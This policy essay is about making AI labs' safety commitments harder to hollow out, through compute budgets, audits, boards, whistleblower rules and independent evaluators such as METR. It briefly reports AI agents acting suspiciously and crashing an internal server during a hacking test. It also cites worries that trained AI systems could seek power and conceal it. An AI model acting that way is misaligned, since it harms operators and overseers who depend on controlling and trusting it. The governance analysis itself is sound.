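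Too much charity also does harm, and the climate research suggests that outsiders are more often too charitable than too suspicious. Announcing a target improved companies' environmental ratings and the tone of their press coverage, while Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty overall for missing one. The alignment community may have made a similar mistake in its charity towards the leaders of AI companies, which Ngo criticises.

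Explaining events away one at a time can hide a pattern. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% estimate that a lab is bad, and over three years the lab shows five unrelated signs, each 1.5 times as common at bad labs as at good ones. An observer who considers each sign alone and then forgets it will never put the chance above 27%, while one who keeps a list will reach about 65%.

How sure one needs to be depends on what one plans to do. Suppose that publicly accusing an innocent lab does three times as much harm as leaving a guilty one alone. An accusation then does more good than harm only if the chance of guilt is above 75%, so even the refusal to record a review, which puts the chance at 71%, isn't quite enough. But a private request to see the record might do an innocent lab only a tenth as much harm as leaving a guilty one alone. The request is then worth making if the chance of guilt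 is above 9%. The starting figure of 20% is already higher than that, so directors could reasonably ask for the record of every review without waiting for something suspicious. Staff are also less likely to take the request as an insult if everyone gets it.

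## What rules would make safety commitments harder to hollow out?

Directors can check the record of every safety review only if someone has kept one. Most of the strong signs of hollow safety talk depend on such records, and the managers with the most to hide often decide whether anyone writes them. Good rules take that decision away from those managers. Managers can still weaken safety work, but the rules can require them to record their decisions, which also makes honest mistakes easier to find.

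### Ring-fenced budgets

OpenAI's superalignment pledge left people arguing about what total the 20% referred to, when the team would get its compute, and which work counted. A ring-fenced budget has to settle all of this in advance. A clause in a lab's budget rules, with invented figures, might read:

> In every quarter of 2027 and 2028, the company will provide the alignment research team with at least 10% of its compute. The total includes every chip the company owns or rents in that quarter, for any purpose, measured in H100-equivalent hours. The company will spread this compute evenly over the quarter, and at least half of it will be on the newest type of chip in use. Work counts towards the 10% only if reviewers outside the team have classified it as alignment research. Only the chief executive may divert this compute, by a signed decision that states the amount and the reason. The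 board's safety committee will receive the decision within five days, and the company will replace the diverted compute in the next quarter. Each quarter, the head of the team will tell the committee directly what the team requested, received and used. The company will publish the totals once a year.

The first paragraph defines the total that the 10% refers to. Suppose the lab has 200 million chip-hours in the first quarter, so it owes the team 20 million. The chief executive diverts 6 million to a product launch, and the team gets 14 million. If the lab has 240 million in the next quarter, it owes the team 24 million plus the missing 6 million, or 30 million. If the chief executive diverts compute every quarter, the directors will be able to see the shortfall grow.

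An operator could obey the clause and still keep the team from doing its work, most easily by providing the chips but refusing to hire the engineers who could use them. The team therefore also reports what it used. The operator could also take resources from safety work that the clause doesn't protect. If alignment research gains 10 million chip-hours and the people who test models for dangerous abilities lose 10 million, the lab can announce a bigger alignment budget without doing any more safety work.

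Governments have had this problem with ring-fenced money. After English councils received a protected grant for public health in 2013, an investigation by the medical journal BMJ found some of them using it to support other services that had lost funding. In the United States, Evans and Zhang (2007) found that each dollar of lottery profits earmarked for schools raised school spending by less than a dollar. Ring-fencing seems to protect only part of the money, so the lab's directors should ask for figures on all its safety teams.

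### Classifying research

The third paragraph of the clause helps only if the people who classify the research have no stake in how it is classified. Each project leader could write half a page on what the project might teach researchers about making models safe, how it would affect capabilities, and whether the company would do it even if nobody cared about alignment. Two reviewers who don't report to the research director would then separately label the project as safety, capabilities or both. The company would publish the totals for each label, and the forty engineers whose director renamed their project would no longer count as safety staff.

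The reviewers will sometimes disagree, as people did over the Anthropic Fellows papers, so the company should also publish how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each label 90 of 100 projects as safety work and the rest as capabilities, and they agree on 82 projects. Two people who handed out the same labels at random would also agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

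kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0, so the reviewers may have agreed only by chance. If each had labelled 50 of the 100 projects as safety work and they had agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.6.

Rewarding a label gives people a reason to misuse it. China offered large tax cuts to companies whose spending on research and development passed a threshold, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of reported research spending. Someone at an AI lab could similarly write project descriptions to suit the reviewers, or split a project in two and submit the safer-sounding half first. Reviewers could counter this by choosing some projects at random, reading their actual plans and talking to the staff. They should also review projects again when they end, since results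 are harder to misrepresent than proposals.

### Written decisions and the power to stop

A rule that covered only product releases would miss many important decisions, because they come long before launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, traces several that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, and such a rule would have missed them all. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to a test of hacking skills, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The public doesn't know whether the board's safety committee heard about any of this.

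A better rule would require a one-page record before the company tests, uses, shares or releases a much more capable model, and before it restarts work after an incident. The record would list the evidence, the reviewers, their objections and one named person who can block the decision. If that person blocked it, work would stop until the board overruled them in writing. An exemption would count only if the person who granted it had signed it. Under this rule, Altman's reported remark that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo would have had no effect until a lawyer signed the exemption.

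NASA received similar advice after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. The accident investigators recommended that an independent engineering authority decide on all waivers of technical requirements. They wanted headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedules or costs.

Written procedures don't always work, though. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. When Ontario made its hospitals adopt checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 of them, although the hospitals reported that staff nearly always completed the forms. Ontario's death rate was already low, so there was less to gain. But some surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist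 was meant to prompt.

An operator could hollow out a lab's safety review by giving the power to block a launch to a loyal deputy, or by sending the reviewer 300 pages the evening before. The board should therefore appoint the person who can block a launch and set a minimum time for review. It should also use training compute or test results to define which models need a review, because a manager can too easily avoid one by calling a new model an update.

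A company can also keep two sets of rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Breaking it can lead to penalties under SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. It leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical danger level, and it applies mostly to models that people outside the company use.

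Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework is weaker than Anthropic's scaling policy and contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei defended the framework and the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. Having two frameworks is weak evidence of bad faith, since a careful lawyer would advise any company to promise less where it can be fined, but it is a good reason for legislators to specify what a framework must contain.

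### Internal audit and the three lines

Someone also has to check that people follow these rules. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that each company should employ auditors who judge whether its risk management works and report to the board. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) places such auditors in a framework that banks and many other companies use. The first line of defence is the people who take risks in their daily work, such as the engineers who train a model and the managers who launch it. Safety, security and legal staff form the second line, which advises and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, and it checks the other two.

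A model tester might find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, while an auditor would check that the filter meant to prevent this is switched on everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that such a check might have caught. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025 but didn't run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026, which is a long time for a basic safeguard to be off. To its credit, the company disclosed the lapse itself in August.

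By 2026, labs had built much of the second line, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. There is much less public evidence of the third line. OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general require an Audit & Risk committee of independent directors, but a committee of part-time directors can't inspect much without its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still treats such auditors as something for labs to introduce. It considers how much technical information they would need, whether to hire them or bring them in from outside, and how often they should report. It also suggests they could help companies carry out their duties under the EU's code of practice.

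Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise an ineffective practice. An operator might have the auditors confirm that every model has a completed review form but never check whether a review has changed a release. The board should choose the audit topics and set the head auditor's pay.

Some evidence from banking supports reporting directly to the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. Better-run banks may have been more likely to choose that arrangement, and a risk officer isn't an auditor, so the finding is suggestive at best.

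### Boards and trusts

A direct line to the board is useful only if the directors can act on what they hear. On paper, OpenAI's directors can. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. Those directors can dismiss executives, and when they make safety decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its investors' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require fixes or halt a release.

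The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee has some real influence, though Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why it asked for the delays.

The same group found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff assigned to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly all of them would be voting on their own seats if the nonprofit tried to remove the company's directors. Two newly appointed directors ran businesses that were prominent OpenAI customers. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's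 board, but had not yet done so.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026. His appointment would keep that promise if he stays off the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano's technical judgement would strengthen oversight.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He worried most that AI systems able to automate AI research could improve themselves very quickly, while training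 that rewards results could teach them to seek power and hide it. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is sensible advice for judging the committee too, because an operator could appoint a respected critic, give them little information, and use their reputation to reassure everyone else. Outsiders could guard against this by asking whether the committee has its own staff and lawyer, how soon it hears about incidents, and how often it delays a model.

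Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors, and can elect and remove a growing share of its directors, up to a majority. They can therefore change who runs the company only by changing its board. A large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust has the most power when investors have little objection to its decisions.

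Even a board's strong formal powers can fail if the staff side with the chief executive, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. Directors with written records and their own lawyers are at least better able to explain a dismissal.

### Protection for employees

Employees are usually the ones who see a safety promise fail, but until 2024 many former OpenAI employees could not talk about it. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

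Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, that he should have, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company the power to take shares back. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't disprove his account. OpenAI removed the terms and released former staff from most of these promises.

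That July, senators asked OpenAI to remove any other terms that could punish critics, such as a power to exclude them from the private sales where staff can cash in their shares. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares. That didn't answer the question, because a company could leave a critic's vested shares in place and still prevent the critic from selling them.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also wanted protection for employees who publish confidential information about risks after every other channel has failed. They argued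 that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they cover illegal conduct, and many dangers from AI were still legal.

Lawmakers have since adopted or proposed some of these rules. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in May 2025.

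| | SB 53 (California) | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Actual or suspected breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
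| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority, and the public if these fail to act or the danger is imminent | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, and lawyers' fees | Compensation and interim relief, and the employer must prove that it didn't retaliate | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

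SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only some employees and some kinds of report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A recruiter who learns that the alignment team never got its chips is probably not covered. A safety researcher who learns the same thing is covered but may have nothing to report, because withholding compute is legal unless the company's published framework promised the compute. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report lawbreaking.

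The act usefully requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. But a developer could comply while assigning risk management to few people and writing in every monthly update that the investigation continues. The EU's rules are broader but mostly help people who work for the labs' European offices.

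None of these lists includes outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who gives an evaluator confidential facts without the employer's permission can lose their job, and probably can't use these laws to get it back. Permission helps, but people can dispute what it covered, as they did over the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026. For now, the safest course is to get written permission that names the evaluator and the topics, and to take evidence of lawbreaking to the authorities. Legislators could protect these disclosures by adding approved evaluators to the list of people an employee may tell, as the 2024 letter in effect proposed.

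Research on corporate fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers may not be enough. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large American fraud cases and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. Most whistleblowers whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Neither the two laws in the table nor the Senate bill offers a reward.

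### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can look for problems that no employee has reported. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much this work depends on the terms of the evaluators' access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which had rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

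Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion in October. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

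Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples, missing from the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them. A reader of the public report would therefore have thought too highly of it.

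Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced much better access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It gave up its veto, but could still redact material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

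The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

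This reason is believable, since evidence about how much AI speeds up a lab's research probably includes the lab's best ideas for speeding it up. But it also means that narrow redaction categories can cover most of what outsiders need. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers still can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence well, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

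### Can an evaluation lend credit a company hasn't earned?

Some critics think outside reviews of this kind do more harm than good. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks by noting that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and that it shares a building with some lab staff, many of whom are friends. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions. Part of its funding came through a programme paid for by a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

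METR itself disclosed the friendships and the shared building. Gyges's complaint dates from September, before Anthropic published its terms, and the loss of the veto answers part of it. METR's reviews also count against the idea that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. But it is still a problem that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Each review also said that METR agrees the risk is low, and a press office could quote that sentence on its own.

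An evaluator's approval is stronger evidence that a model is safe if the evaluator rarely approves unsafe ones. Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe enough to release, and an evaluator approves 95% of the safe models and 80% of the unsafe ones. It approves 76 safe models and 16 unsafe ones, so an approved model has an 83% chance of being safe, compared with 80% before the evaluation. If the evaluator approved only 10% of the unsafe models, that chance would be 97%. The public sees the same approval in both cases and may trust it equally.

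Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are turning to verification too soon, because labs' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Other scientists could then check the evaluators' reasoning, and it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The November redactions show how hard it will be to publish the best evidence when it is also a trade secret.

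The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

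AI companies could copy most of this. A public body or an industry fund could choose and pay the evaluators, and a second team could repeat part of each review. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to more, but it chose them all itself. A company would gain much less from a friendly evaluator if it couldn't choose the next one. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and most of their staff know people at the labs.
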